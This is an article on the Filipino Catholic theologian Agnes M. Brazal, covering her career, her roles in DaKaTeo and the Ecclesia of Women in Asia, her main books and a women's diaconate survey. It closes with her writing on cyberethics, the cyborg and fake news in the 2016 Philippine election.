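# Agnes M. Brazal: career, books and writing on digital technology

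## Who is Agnes Brazal, and what posts has she held?

Agnes M. Brazal is a Filipino Catholic theologian who teaches at De La Salle University in Manila. Her field is theological ethics, also called moral theology, which draws on religious sources, reason and experience to study how people should act. She writes on migration, gender, church life and Philippine culture, and since the early 2010s she has also written on digital technology. She helped found DaKaTeo, the Catholic Theological Society of the Philippines, and the Ecclesia of Women in Asia (EWA), an association of Catholic women theologians that began in 2002.

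Brazal works in liberation theology and postcolonial theology, the two traditions named in the subtitle of her 2019 book, *Liberation-Postcolonial Ethics in the Philippines*. Liberation theology starts from the situation of the poor and oppressed and aims to change it. Postcolonial theology examines how colonial rule shaped belief, language and power, and draws on what colonial rule pushed aside. Her reading of *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, is a small example of her approach. The letter describes nature as both a nurturing mother and a vulnerable sister. In *Ethics of Care in Laudato Si’*, Brazal (2021) objects that these images repeat a patriarchal habit of linking women with nature, fragility and care, and so indirectly weaken the case for men to do their share of care work.

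That argument is at least as feminist as it is postcolonial, and other scholars place her in both traditions. In the doctoral thesis *'Postcolonial' Feminist Theologizing in the Philippines*, Sanchez (2018) studied her alongside two other Filipino theologians, Mary John Mananzan and Judette Gallares, and argued that all three value Philippine identity while resisting "machismo nationalism", a male-centred patriotism that can accompany resistance to colonial power. The thesis is not fully independent of Brazal, who sat on its proposal board as adviser in 2015, though Jose Mario Francisco advised the finished work.

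Brazal and her colleagues now use the word "synodality" for their own way of working. It means that the whole Catholic Church, including lay people, consults and discerns together. Pope Francis said in 2015 that God expects the Church to follow this path in the third millennium, and a Synod on Synodality met in Rome in October 2023. Abraham and Burke (2026), in *Ecclesia of Women as Synodal Third Space*, admit that the idea fits awkwardly with a church that clergy have long run from the top. They find an early precedent in the Council of Jerusalem, described in Acts 15, where the disciples listened to Peter and Paul before reaching out to Gentiles. In an abstract on the journal page Theological Studies' *Agnes M. Brazal*, Brazal writes that maximum participation will necessarily produce divergences and conflicts.

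### From Samar to Leuven

Brazal did practical church work before she became an academic. The biographical note to a sermon by Brazal (2018), in *Solemnity of Christ the King*, says she worked as a community organiser, a campus minister and a trainer of social development workers. She also coordinated the Basic Ecclesial Community programme of the Diocese of Catarman, on the island of Samar. Basic Ecclesial Communities are small local groups of Catholics who pray together and act on shared problems, and they have been one of the main places where liberation theology is put into practice in ordinary parish life.

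Brazal's degrees are certain, but their dates are less so. According to Wikipedia, she earned a first degree in management engineering in 1981 and later spent a period at Maryhill School of Theology in the Philippines. She then earned a licentiate (the church degree between the bachelor's and the doctorate) in 1994 and a doctorate in 1998, both at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven (KU Leuven) in Belgium. Her De La Salle University staff profile, *Brazal, Agnes M*, confirms both Leuven degrees, each in its church and its civil form, but gives no dates. The Wikipedia dates fit her academic work at the time. She published essays in 1995 and 1996, several of them in the journal *Inter-Sectiones*, and gave a paper in Quezon City in November 1998.

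The profile does not name her dissertation, so those essays are the best guide to her interests as a student. The earliest, from 1995, assessed Pope John Paul II's teaching on labour and culture in the light of Hegel and Marx. In 1996 she wrote about a shift then under way in Third World liberation theologies and what it implied for theological knowledge. The same year she published *Inculturation* in the journal *Questions liturgiques*. Inculturation is the process by which Christian faith and worship take root in a particular culture, and the essay's full title asks whether it could serve as a model for feminist revisions of the liturgy. Feminists and defenders of local cultures have often disagreed, since local customs can treat women no better than Roman ones do. The title alone does not show how she answered the question. Her later writing returns to work and class, and it again treats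 culture as a resource and feminism as a test of it.

### Teaching posts, visiting chairs and awards

Brazal has spent her teaching career at three Philippine institutions. Maryhill's journal, *MST Review*, published seven of her articles between 1997 and 2009, including a reprint of the inculturation essay. At St. Vincent School of Theology in Quezon City, she directed the Office for Research and Publications and coordinated the graduate programme. She held both posts in 2014, when Global Sisters Report interviewed her, and a catalogue entry in IxTheo, a theological library database, lists them for 2015.

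By 2018 she had moved to De La Salle University. The university's *Research and Publications*, the fullest dated record of her career, lists her at about that time as associate professor and research fellow. She has since become a full professor, according to the Berkley Center's *Agnes M. Brazal* and a contributor's note for a recent book on Filipino Christianity, reproduced by The Portobello Bookshop. An older profile, Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church's *Agnes M. Brazal*, still lists her as associate professor, probably because nobody has updated it.

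In 2017 Brazal held the D'Angelo Visiting Chair of Humanities at St. John's University in New York, where she lectured on whether capitalism kills, fifty years after *Populorum Progressio*, Pope Paul VI's letter on development. She also held the William Duffy visiting chair at Boston College, where she gave five lectures on Filipino theology. De La Salle lists the Boston lectures under 2017 but dates them January to April 2018, so one of the two must be a mistake. She has also been a visiting research fellow at Leuven and a senior research fellow at DePaul University in Chicago.

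Brazal won her first international prize in 2003, in an essay contest on religious identity and migration run by the Institute of Missiology at Missio, a Catholic mission agency in Aachen, Germany. Her essay was about an emerging "Mindanawon" identity in Mindanao, the southern Philippine island region where Muslims, Christians and indigenous peoples live side by side. Of the anthologies she co-edited, *Body and Sexuality* was a finalist for the Philippine National Book Award in 2007, and *Living With(out) Borders* took third place in the immigration category of the Catholic Press Association's awards in 2017.

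Much of her influence has probably come from editing and committee work. From 2006 to 2014 she edited the theology and religious studies series of Ateneo de Manila University Press, which published more than ten books in that time. She advised the Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences at its plenary assembly in Korea in 2004. Since 2007 she has helped plan the work of Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, an international network of moral theologians, and in 2016 she joined the advisory board of *Theological Studies*, a leading Catholic journal.

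### DaKaTeo

The Philippine society grew out of a circle of friends, according to De Guzman and Brazal's (2025) history in *Hapág*, a journal from St. Vincent School of Theology. Between 2000 and 2002, eight Filipino graduates of Leuven's theology faculty, including De Guzman and Brazal, met to discuss the state of theology in the Philippines. They called themselves Groep Fonske, after a statue in Leuven of a student reading a book. Georges de Schrijver, a Jesuit professor who had mentored many of them, urged them to form an association modelled on one he knew in India.

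The founders also had a practical grievance. Theologians who came home with a doctorate usually ended up in administrative jobs in seminaries, universities and dioceses, and set aside their research. An association might keep them writing. Earlier attempts had failed, and the founders thought this was because members differed too much in outlook and training. Groep Fonske therefore began with people who held a doctorate or a licentiate and already agreed on a good deal. This was a sensible way to start, but it left DaKaTeo with narrow entry requirements, which De Guzman and Brazal now want to broaden.

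The group went public with a symposium at De La Salle on October 25 and 26, 2002, on fundamentalism and pluralism in the Church. In the book that followed, Brazal wrote about *pakikipagkapwa*, the Filipino practice of treating others as fellow human beings, and asked whether it could teach respect for people who are different. Members refined their vision and mission statements at a gathering in Tagaytay in 2004. The name, Damdaming Katoliko sa Teolohiya, came out of the same meetings, and the founders translate it as the "sense of the Catholic faith". The statements commit members to a "just and inclusive Church and society" and to solidarity with the oppressed. According to De La Salle's list, Brazal was vice-president from 2002 to 2006 and president in 2010–11. She sat on the board until 2011 and returned in 2013.

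For the 2025 essay she and Emmanuel de Guzman went through the published papers of twenty-six DaKaTeo conferences, from 2002 to 2023, along with the society's public statements. They wanted to know how far its habits matched the synodal theology that Francis had asked for in *Ad Theologiam Promovendam*, a letter of November 2023, and that the Rome synod had implied a few days earlier. They name six traits:

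- **Contextual.** Members start from what ordinary people face and look for causes with the help of other disciplines. Some blame global capitalism. Others point to a "globalized technocracy" that steers people's choices for the benefit of the market.
- **Discerning.** They reread scripture and church teaching for what harms and what gives life. Levy Lanaria, for instance, welcomed Francis's sympathy for real families in *Amoris Laetitia* (2016) but thought that the document still failed to recognise the variety of family forms.
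- **Prophetic.** They speak up where it may cost them, as on the 2013 reproductive health law and on sexual abuse by clergy.
- **Dialogical and inclusive.** At a 2008 conference on sexual violence, survivors gave their testimony first, and the theologians answered only afterwards.
- **Directed at change in teaching and pastoral work.** Most conferences are open to people from parishes, schools and grassroots groups, and non-members usually present on the first day.
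- **A safe space for fellowship.** The society tries to be a community of friends in which members can test new ideas.

Some caution is warranted because two founders are assessing their own society. They looked for signs of synodality and found them, but they did not compare DaKaTeo with any other association or count the papers that showed no such signs. Some of the evidence is still good, and as an outsider I think the best of it is a quarrel.

 

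In the 2022 elections some priests openly backed candidates. Daniel Franklin Pilario argued that church law lets them do so when the rights of the Church or the common good require it. At that year's DaKaTeo conference, Eric Marcelo Genilo argued that partisan priests had damaged the Church's moral credibility. DaKaTeo had endorsed Leni Robredo for president, so Genilo's paper suggests that members can question political engagement in front of colleagues who favour it.

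The essay ends with an unusually frank list of shortcomings. Bishops have come to open conferences but seldom to discuss hard questions. Theologians in the global south still cite northern authors more than their own neighbours. Members in distress, sometimes because of other members, have mostly confided in a few people over "wine or beer and cheese". De Guzman and Brazal propose a non-voting category of "Friends of DaKaTeo" for people without theology degrees, and more work on LGBTQ+ questions and women deacons. They also report that individual members volunteered to help the Philippine bishops' synodality team with disputed topics, including sexuality, the end of life and artificial intelligence, but do not say who took which topic.

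At least one of these proposals still draws some interest. A conference report, *Pagbubukang Liwayway o Banagbanag Rethinking Theology amidst Violence* (2026), lists "Queering Hope" among the session themes, along with structural violence, education and mental health.

### The Ecclesia of Women in Asia

In 2001, theologians met in India to reflect on *Ecclesia in Asia*, Pope John Paul II's 1999 response to a synod of Asian bishops. Only four women took part, Brazal told Global Sisters Report. She said there were already many women theologians in Asia, "but they were not visible". A few of those present decided to call a meeting of their own. According to Abraham and Burke, they took inspiration for its name from the German theologian Karl Rahner.

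The meeting ran from November 24 to 29, 2002, in Bangkok. Abraham and Burke count fifty-five women theologians, as does Stephanie Puen, a later coordinator of EWA, in a 2025 interview with Global Sisters Report. A month after the event, Cruz and Burke reported sixty women from eighteen countries in *Asian women theologians make voices heard*. The higher figure may include the Protestant guests. Participants had posted thirty papers online beforehand and split into groups on subjects such as violence, church structures and the Bible. Cruz and Burke describe disagreement over method and note that many circles disdained the word "feminist". Brazal remembers that it was not clear at first whether EWA was a feminist group, and that members only later agreed to call it one.

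EWA aimed to encourage research, which its founders thought Asian women lacked most. They wanted this research to draw on Asian realities and the religious experience of the poor, and to engage with other disciplines and faiths. They also wanted academics to work alongside women doing theology in parishes and villages.

Accounts of Brazal's role in EWA differ slightly. According to De La Salle's dated list, she was the first coordinator in 2004, a consultant from 2005 to 2010, and joint treasurer from 2012. Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church calls her "one of the first coordinators", and Global Sisters Report says she became joint treasurer in 2005. The dated list is more reliable. The interviewer may have confused the treasurer role with the consultancy, which the list says began in 2005, but the conflict is unresolved. Brazal also arranged video links between EWA conferences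 and universities abroad from 2011 to 2018, and with Rasika Pieris she introduced the papers of the tenth conference, held in February 2022. In *Preface*, Brazal and Pieris (2023) dedicate that collection to everyone who had sustained EWA over its first twenty years.

In the 2014 interview Brazal called on the Church to have at least one full-time woman theologian in every theological school, "for a start". She said most schools did not have one, even in the Philippines. Asia had more than 110 women with doctorates in theology or related fields, but few found jobs in seminaries or theological schools. The women seminaries took on often helped with the formation of future priests instead of teaching theology as professors. EWA had learned of women who taught without pay until they got tenure.

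She linked this to what future priests learn. In a 2004 survey of Philippine seminaries, seminarians no longer believed that women and men are naturally unequal, yet 44.8 per cent were undecided or gave no answer when asked to describe their relations with the women involved in their training. They also ranked gender among the least of their concerns. The survey does not show that a woman professor would change any of this, and Brazal offered no figures on unpaid teaching. But her case for the post doesn't really need this evidence, because if qualified women exist and schools do not hire them, that is unfair whatever the seminarians think.

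Brazal seems aware that one professor per school could easily become a token. She said a separate course on feminist theology was a step forward, but that ideally the perspective should run through every subject. She had similar reservations about Francis's appointment of women to the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine. She thought they were good theologians but represented a single perspective on women, and none of them came from Latin America, Africa or Asia.

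## What do Brazal's main books argue?

*A Theology of Southeast Asia* (Brazal, 2019), which grew out of Brazal's Duffy Lectures at Boston College, is her fullest account of how to do theology from Asia. Two chapters cover method. The other four cover feminism in the Philippine Church, the land struggles of indigenous peoples, the money migrants send home, and Facebook's part in populism. The underlying problem throughout is how a Filipino theologian can use local ideas as moral concepts without pretending that local culture is fixed or innocent.

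### The method

Brazal starts from vernacular hermeneutics, which means interpreting Christian faith through local languages and ideas. Filipino theologians had done this for half a century. According to Timothy Lim's review of *A Theology of Southeast Asia* (2021) in Reading Religion, Vitaliano Gorospe objected to Western contempt for Filipino values in the 1960s, and Dionisio Miranda rethought personhood and conscience around *loob*, a person's inner self, in the 1980s. By 2010, postmodern critics were attacking the approach. They had made room for marginal voices but doubted that a people has a single cultural identity to speak from, which Brazal called ironic in *Redeeming the Vernacular*. As the title suggests, she wanted to repair the approach rather than drop it.

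Brazal takes a three-step method from liberation theology, which she explained at a round table published in *Rapprochements Between Theology and the Social Sciences* (Brazal, Dionisio and colleagues, 2015). The theologian first "sees", analysing a social situation with the help of sociology and other disciplines. Since this alone would just be sociology, the theologian then "discerns", reading the situation in the light of scripture and tradition, and finally acts.

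Brazal said that discernment works in both directions, because a situation can also lead the Church to reread scripture and even revise doctrine. When the moderator asked for an example, she chose socialism. Pius XI had written in 1931 that nobody could be both a sincere Catholic and a true socialist, yet John XXIII later accepted social ownership of certain industries. The example only weakly supports her point, since a pope can accept this without accepting socialism.

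Postcolonial theory adds the question of who gets to define a culture. Brazal uses "post" to mean the wish to get beyond colonial power in all its forms, including the power of multinational companies over formally independent states, not to mean that colonial rule is over. In a review of *A Theology of Southeast Asia*, Isherwood (2019) adds the continuing Western influence on academic work, perhaps even on the concept "postcolonial". Brazal draws on Edward Said, Homi Bhabha and Gayatri Spivak, the best-known theorists in the field, but takes her three-part frame (vernacular, liberationist, postcolonial) from the biblical scholar R. S. Sugirtharajah. Lim finds this odd, because the Sugirtharajah book Brazal relies on dates from 2001 and the field had moved on by the time Brazal lectured. Lim's complaint that the source is dated is fair, but she does not name a conclusion of Brazal's that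 the newer books would have changed.

Brazal analyses power using the work of Stuart Hall, the Jamaican-born British cultural theorist. In a review of *A Theology of Southeast Asia*, Bretzke lists the five processes in Hall's "circuit of culture": representation, identity, production, consumption and regulation. Brazal uses Hall to examine Gawad Kalinga, a Philippine movement that builds housing for poor families. Applying the circuit to such a movement would mean asking how its organisers depict the poor, how residents come to see themselves, who produces the message, who takes it up, and who sets the rules.

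According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Brazal also meant to correct earlier liberation-postcolonial writing's neglect of structural and systemic power. In *Review by Paul S. Chung*, Chung doubts that Hall is the right guide for this. Hall studied how the political, economic and cultural parts of society connect, and Brazal values his reading of Marx on the production of commodities. Chung replies that Marx was describing commodity fetishism, which has little to do with Hall's method, and that liberation ethics needs a more direct social-scientific analysis of unjust systems. Brazal's chapter on migrants' earnings is probably the best place to judge the dispute, because she has to connect a personal virtue with an economy there.

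### *Utang na loob*

*Utang na loob* combines *utang* (debt) with *loob* (the inner self). *Reassessing the Ethics of Utang na Loob* (Mabaquiao and Piamonte, 2024) describes it as an informal obligation to reciprocate significant help received at a difficult time. English speakers sometimes translate it as "debt of gratitude", but Brazal uses "debt of solidarity".

She applies the idea to remittances, the money that overseas workers send to their families and a major source of income for the Philippine economy. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

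1. Remittances belong to a gift economy, in which people give and return help without a price or a contract.
2. This practice connects with a Christian theology of gift.
3. *Utang na loob* is therefore more than a custom. It can be a virtue.
4. Like other virtues, it has corresponding vices, and a person can have too little of it or too much.
5. Neoliberal capitalism is a "structure of vice", and Filipinos need "structures of virtue" to replace it.

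Under the fourth step, a nurse in Dubai presumably has too little *utang na loob* if she cuts off the parents who paid for her training, and too much if she works herself ill to support able-bodied brothers. The fifth step matters more, because without it Brazal would be preaching to migrants about duties they already carry. A family that depends on one absent member can turn gratitude into pressure even if no one in it is especially greedy, and advice about moderation will not create jobs at home.

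Mabaquiao and Piamonte point out that anyone who calls *utang na loob* a virtue has to account for its harmful forms. For example, a politician might pay a hospital bill and later expect the family's votes. Brazal can reply that this is a vice of excess. That reply may be too convenient, since if every bad case counts as an excess, no case could count against the virtue. She needs an independent test of when a debt has gone too far. Her translation may supply one, because a politician can demand gratitude from people he has helped but can hardly call buying their votes solidarity.

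Bretzke considers this chapter the strongest and most creative in the book. He objects, however, that Brazal presumes what theology is more than she explains it, and that she should have said more clearly what inculturation means theologically in the Philippines. Chung questions Brazal's "vernacular cosmopolitanism", by which she means valuing local wisdom while opening it to exchange with other cultures. He asks whether the vernacular is cosmopolitan at all, and warns that English still carries colonial authority in Southeast Asia. The translation "debt of solidarity" is a good test of his worry. Solidarity is a standard term of Catholic social teaching, so using it makes the Filipino idea easier to defend. It also changes the idea, because a debt of gratitude is owed to a benefactor, while solidarity can extend to people who never did the debtor a favour.

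In the chapter on indigenous peoples, Brazal begins with disputes over land and a clash of worldviews, considers the Philippine Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act, interprets sustainability as the flourishing of these peoples, and ends with the role of the local church. In the chapter on feminism, she describes "Bai theology", which she regards as the main strand of postcolonial feminist theology in the Philippines. In the last chapter, she argues for another Filipino concept, *hiya* or shame, as a virtue for social media.

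Chung objects to two omissions. Brazal calls the Church's stance towards LGBTQ+ people important but does not discuss it at length, and she does not analyse the legacy of racism, although the United States colonised the Philippines amid talk of "the white man's burden". The second omission is more surprising in a postcolonial book. Lim also thinks the title is too broad for a study of the Philippines. Both reviewers praise the book, though, and Lim calls it indispensable for Filipino theologies that local academic presses published and few foreigners have read. Brazal does not seem to have answered her reviewers in print, but she and de Guzman later called for more work on LGBTQ+ questions in their essay on DaKaTeo.

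### *Intercultural Church* and the edited books

Brazal had already written about migrants with Emmanuel de Guzman in *Intercultural Church: Bridge of Solidarity in the Migration Context* (2015). Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church's announcement *New Book from Agnes M. Brazal & Emmanuel S. de Guzman* calls it one of the first books to consider what migration means for the nature of the Church. Brazal and de Guzman place migration within a global capitalist economy. They use Hall and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to include power in their discussion of culture, since people from different cultures seldom meet as equals. They then assess current metaphors for the Church, identify new models that have emerged among migrants, and propose their own, the "bridge of solidarity".

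Brazal used the bridge image before the book appeared. De La Salle University lists a talk she gave in Taipei in 2011 on Basic Ecclesial Communities, with "Church as Bridge of Solidarity" in its title. A bridge joins two banks and leaves them distinct, which suits authors who want cultures to meet without one absorbing the other. But the image can also make the Church look like a third party between migrants and their hosts, when many of the migrants are Catholics. Brazal and de Guzman (2016) describe the situation better in *Intercultural church*, a chapter on Asia, when they ask what it means to be church "among peoples of difference" who are struggling to find a place in one space. They set the Asian churches within four general models of response to migration and consider how existing ministries could become more intercultural.

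Brazal's edited books cover many of the same subjects, with contributions from other writers. Those on women include *Body and Sexuality*, by Asian women theologians, and a collection on Catholic feminism in the Philippines that she edited with Virginia Fabella. Her books on migration include the Asian collection *Faith on the Move* (2008) and two volumes of wider scope from 2016. That year she also co-edited *Theology and Power* and a reassessment of the Second Plenary Council of the Philippines, a national church assembly held in 1991. *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia* (2014) is part of her work on digital culture.

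### Care in *Laudato Si'*

Brazal objects to the images of mother and sister earth in *Laudato Si'* partly because of how care work is divided between women and men. Brazal cites a 2018 International Labour Organization report, which found that women do three-quarters of unpaid care work and that the gap with men would take 210 years to close at the current rate. Francis asks everyone to care for creation but never asks why care falls mainly to women. He quotes the Philippine bishops' 1988 letter on the environment for its remark about coral but leaves out its passage on women at the forefront of the ecological movement.

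Brazal also draws on her postcolonial argument to reject some feminists' view of women as a single group that is naturally close to nature, or always the most vulnerable. In one Philippine coastal community, 66 per cent of those who died in Typhoon Haiyan were men, because they had stayed to guard belongings and livestock while women and children went to evacuation centres. A study of thirty coastal villages found that the men, who did the fishing, felt more connected with nature than the women did. Brazal also cites a study of 141 countries in which women were more likely than men to die in disasters. The local cases still support her argument, because she claims only that vulnerability and closeness to nature depend on people's work and circumstances.

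Population is the hardest part of the article because her feminist and postcolonial commitments conflict. Critics in the global south see foreign money for population control as neocolonial, and Brazal agrees that donors should not make it a condition of aid. But she faults Francis for avoiding voluntary fertility reduction, which some environmental scientists consider necessary, and wants education to give women a voice in the matter. Her evidence that larger families find it harder to leave poverty is less secure, because it rests on a correlation in Philippine studies, and poverty may also lead people to have more children.

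Brazal ends by discussing images of God. Francis wrote that the figure of a Father who alone owns the world is the best check on human domination, but she doubts that more fatherly rule is the solution. As an alternative, she points to Ciudad Mistica, a Philippine religious group whose members see the Trinity as a family that includes God as Mother and Father. She admits that some of its beliefs are heretical by Christian standards, but uses it to direct readers back to Sophia, the female figure of divine wisdom in the Hebrew scriptures. She concedes that new images of God will not by themselves redistribute housework.

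### Yin-yang and the Church

Many Catholic documents assign the Church's inner life to clergy and the outside world to laypeople, and give women and men complementary roles. In *Church as Sacrament of Yin-yang Harmony*, Brazal (2019) argues that these two divisions support each other and keep laypeople, especially women, out of authority. Since 1983, canon law has let laypeople hold many church posts, but it reserves the power of governance for the ordained.

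Asian bishops had already called the Church a "sacrament of harmony", meaning a visible sign of harmony that also helps to bring it about. Brazal thinks they never worked out what this implied for laypeople and women, and she uses yin and yang to do so. The words first described the shady and sunny sides of a hill, which change places as the sun moves. They are also relative, so the moon is yin compared with the sun but yang compared with the night sky.

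Following the scholar Robin Wang, Brazal argues that Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian thinker of the second century BCE, made yin and yang rigidly female and male and ranked yang above yin at a time when the emperor needed an ideology of unity. She wants to restore the older, fluid sense. This continues her 2010 project of reclaiming local concepts from people who had used them to serve their own power.

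If anyone, clerical or lay, male or female, can be yin in one setting and yang in another, nobody has a natural claim to the active roles. Brazal supports parish councils with elected members and real decision-making power, a role for laypeople in choosing bishops, and the inclusion of qualified laypeople in the Vatican's administration. She also favours a teaching office whose authority rests jointly on bishops, theologians and the faithful's own sense of belief.

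Brazal anticipates the objection that harmony means keeping quiet. Daoists value *wu-wei*, or non-striving, which many people take for passivity. She answers that it is closer to "active waiting", and that Christians must add prophetic criticism to it. The Asian bishops themselves warned against "sinful counterfeit harmony" that serves vested interests.

Brazal also comes close to the stereotype she has just taken apart, a difficulty that gets less attention. She cites research that girls are on average more sensitive to other people's emotions, and suggests that women leaders would help to balance the Church's excess of yang. Her case for reform would be easier to defend without this claim, and arguably without yin and yang too, since she takes several of the reforms from Western theologians who did not need the symbol. But the symbol does give East Asian Catholics a way to recognise the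 argument as their own.

### The survey on women deacons

Deacons are ordained ministers who may baptise, preach and bless marriages but not hear confessions. The Second Vatican Council restored the permanent diaconate, which is open to married men, and in 2023 the Vatican approved it for the Philippines. For *Pastoral animators’ beliefs and attitudes towards women’s diaconate in the Philippines* (2025), Brazal, Camarines and colleagues asked church workers what they thought about admitting women to it.

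In 2024, the researchers circulated a questionnaire through Facebook pages and email and conducted some interviews in person. They kept 415 of 508 responses. All the respondents had worked in Philippine parishes or dioceses with Basic Ecclesial Communities or mission stations, and about 69 per cent were women. Respondents first answered questions testing their knowledge of deacons, then read a short explanation and rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

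| Statement (shortened) | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Allow women deacons, since women and men receive the Spirit's gifts equally in baptism | 74.6% |
| Allow them, since women already do deacons' tasks in remote areas | 73.9% |
| Let properly trained women preach at Mass | 69.0% |
| Ordination as deacons can give women governing power and make the Church less clerical | 65.2% |
| Machismo is the core reason the Church refuses women official leadership | 57.5% |
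| The Church must first be certain that it ordained women deacons in the past | 50.4% |
| Women deacons will discourage men from ministry | 27.8% |
| Oppose ordaining them, because women will ask for the priesthood next | 26.9% |

The authors report much lower support, 41.0 per cent, for ordaining women as permanent deacons. They averaged the shares who disagreed with two negative statements, rather than asking directly. One statement was that the Church should have women deacons but not ordain them (38.1 per cent disagreed), and the other was that ordaining them would reinforce clericalism (43.7 per cent). Someone could easily agree that ordination would reinforce clericalism and still want women ordained. The average scores on both statements fell near the middle of the scale, so it is safer to say that respondents were divided than that 41 per cent were in favour.

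The sample limits the other figures too. Respondents passed the questionnaire on to people they knew, and a large sample does not make up for that. Almost half had postgraduate degrees and about a third were priests or members of religious orders, which Brazal and colleagues say may have inflated support. They call their explanation neutral, but just before respondents answered, it told them that Phoebe, a woman, is the only disciple the Bible explicitly calls a deacon, which helps the case for women deacons.

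Respondents aged 18 to 25 knew least about deacons and were less favourable to women in the role, so time alone may not settle the question. The authors recommend education in parishes, especially for young people. This is in slight tension with Brazal's view that the experience of ordinary believers can challenge tradition. A sceptical bishop might ask why support for women deacons counts as a reason for change while hesitation about ordaining them is treated as a need for education. The authors can reply that some of the hesitation comes from mistakes, such as the belief that the diaconate is only a step towards the priesthood. But they found only a weak correlation between that belief and opposition to ordaining women, and they ask for further research on whether one causes the other.

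## How did Brazal come to write about digital culture?

Brazal came to the subject fairly late, and she does not seem to have explained in print what led her to it. Her publications go back to 1995, but none of the titles that De La Salle University lists for her before 2011 concerns the internet. The preface to *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia* (2014), an anthology she edited with the Indian feminist theologian Kochurani Abraham, comes closest to giving a reason. EWA had organised all its conferences online, through Yahoo groups and a website, and the preface cites the association as proof of the "space and power" that such tools give women. This accounts for Brazal's own interest only indirectly, but as an early coordinator of EWA she had depended on an online community for years before she wrote about one.

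Digital culture first appears in Brazal's work at EWA's fifth conference, held in Kuala Lumpur in November 2011. The guest speakers were Jac SM Kee, a Malaysian activist who spoke on technology and violence against women, and Pauline Hope Cheong, a communication scholar who spoke on religious authority online. For one hour, a Skype link let audiences at five American universities and colleges hear three papers by EWA members, including Brazal's on "cyborg spirituality". De La Salle lists her as the organiser of that link and of later ones from Bangalore in 2013, Tagaytay in 2016 and Ho Chi Minh City in 2018. The stated aim was to make theologians "in the margins" heard outside their own region.

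Brazal was soon invited to speak on the subject. In October 2013 she spoke to the Philippine bishops' commission on culture about "Cyberspace and the New Evangelization". "New Evangelization" is the Catholic term for preaching afresh in countries that are already Christian. In January 2014 she lectured in Seattle, Spokane and Berkeley on solidarity in the "(cyber-) body of Christ". Church documents on communications from 1970 to 2005 mostly treated media as a tool for spreading the faith, according to *Cyberchurch* (Jacoba and Brazal, 2025), although Pope John Paul II began in 2002 to describe the internet as a place people inhabit. Brazal usually writes about the internet as a place too, and mostly about how people treat each other there.

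### *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia*

Brazal and Abraham thought that research on cyberethics, the ethics of conduct and power on the internet and in digital networks, had neglected Asia. Scholars began to study Asian cyberspace only after the 1990s, and they relied largely on Western categories without examining the societies where people made and used the technology. Yet Asia was home to Samsung and Sony, and about eighteen Asian countries already had more mobile subscriptions than people. The editors wanted to know how the internet and Asian cultures shape each other, and what this means for women and religion.

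Most of the eleven chapters began as papers at the Kuala Lumpur conference. Virginia Saldanha asks whether the digital revolution is creating a "flat world" for Indian women. Jeane Peracullo asks whether Japanese and Filipino women online resist male and capitalist fantasies or collude with them. Jennifer Villagonzalo, who had taught English at a call centre company, writes about the ethics of call centre jobs. Other chapters cover migrant workers, faith apps and photography as a spiritual practice. Christina Astorga, in a review quoted on the publisher's page for *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia*, calls the book groundbreaking and predicts that it will force theologians to rethink old concepts.

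Brazal's own chapter comes last. Its title is "A Cyborg Spirituality and Its Theo-Anthropological Foundation", though a library's contents list for *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia* has "Spirited Cyborgs", probably from an earlier draft. "Theo-anthropological" refers to a theological account of what a human being is. The account that Brazal (2020) gives in *Recasting Ethics of Face and Hiya (Shame)* is probably close to the chapter's:

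1. A cyborg is an organism that extends its capacities through technology, so anyone who works or shops by phone is one.
2. The phone is then part of the person and no longer just a tool. Brazal takes this idea from Donna Haraway, a pioneer of cyborg theory.
3. "Virtual" means intangible, which is different from unreal. Nobody can touch a play or a digital file, but both exist.
4. When people meet online, they lose sight of each other's concrete bodies, but they remain embodied and others can hurt them.

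Brazal has in mind the case of Jake Baker, who posted a fantasy about molesting and murdering a female student. His lawyer said the post was only "words floating in space". Brazal rightly rejects this excuse, but she may not need the idea of the cyborg to do so, since a threat can terrify someone whether or not her phone is part of her. The idea helps more when someone attacks an avatar, a user's figure in a virtual world, because it suggests that the attacker has wronged the user herself. *Longing for Transcendence* (Vicini and Brazal, 2015) starts from a similar view of the cyborg. Andrea Vicini, a Jesuit ethicist, had helped arrange the 2011 Skype session.

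### Peace, Mindanao and fake news

Australian Catholic theologians invited Brazal to Sydney for the fiftieth anniversary of *Pacem in Terris*, Pope John XXIII's 1963 letter on peace, according to Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church's *Commemoration of John XXIII’s Pacem in Terris (1963) held in Sydney* (2013). Her paper, *Pacem in terris in a digital age* (2014), argues that the letter still matters because the information era has produced new sources of conflict. Brazal applies the letter's four principles for human relationships (truth, justice, freedom and solidarity) and its emphasis on human rights, and takes up its hope that media can build bridges.

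She also discusses the need for a transnational authority to deal with problems that cross borders. The idea applies well to the internet, where someone in one country can threaten a victim in another through a company based in a third. But an authority with the power to remove threats everywhere could also remove dissent, and Brazal's later writing is cautious about giving even national governments that power.

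In December 2014 she gave a lecture in Manila on interfaith dialogue and peacebuilding in the Kusog Mindanaw Yahoo group. The topic fits with her prize-winning essay on Mindanawon identity. De La Salle lists no published version of the lecture, so her findings are unclear.

By 2017 she was less hopeful about the internet. *Fake News, Facebook, and “Ethics in Internet”* (Brazal, 2017) describes the campaign that helped Rodrigo Duterte win the Philippine presidency in May 2016. Public relations firms paid trolls up to 100,000 pesos a month, roughly $2,000, to manage clients' social media campaigns. Many used fake accounts and bots, which could send a thousand posts a minute and make a candidate look more popular than he was. Threats of rape and death continued after the election. Brazal notes that some people traced the use of Facebook "warriors" to the previous administration, whose warriors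 were unpaid volunteers.

Brazal turns for guidance to *Ethics in Internet*, a Vatican document from 2002, before Facebook existed. Its test for any use of media is the common good. It accepts censorship only as a last resort but says laws on libel and hate speech should apply online. It also says those who shape the internet's structure have an "especially serious duty" to serve the common good, and calls on schools to teach people to judge what they read. Brazal also advises people to check a meme before sharing it, add a footnote with its source, and "starve the troll" by not replying.

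The advice is sensible, but it does not match the problem she describes, because careful readers cannot keep up with a bot that posts a thousand times a minute. Facebook could do much more, and Brazal is rather gentle with it. She reports that the company planned to detect inauthentic posts and show them lower in the feed, and that it admitted this would not eliminate fake news, but she does not ask whether Facebook profits from the attention trolls attract.

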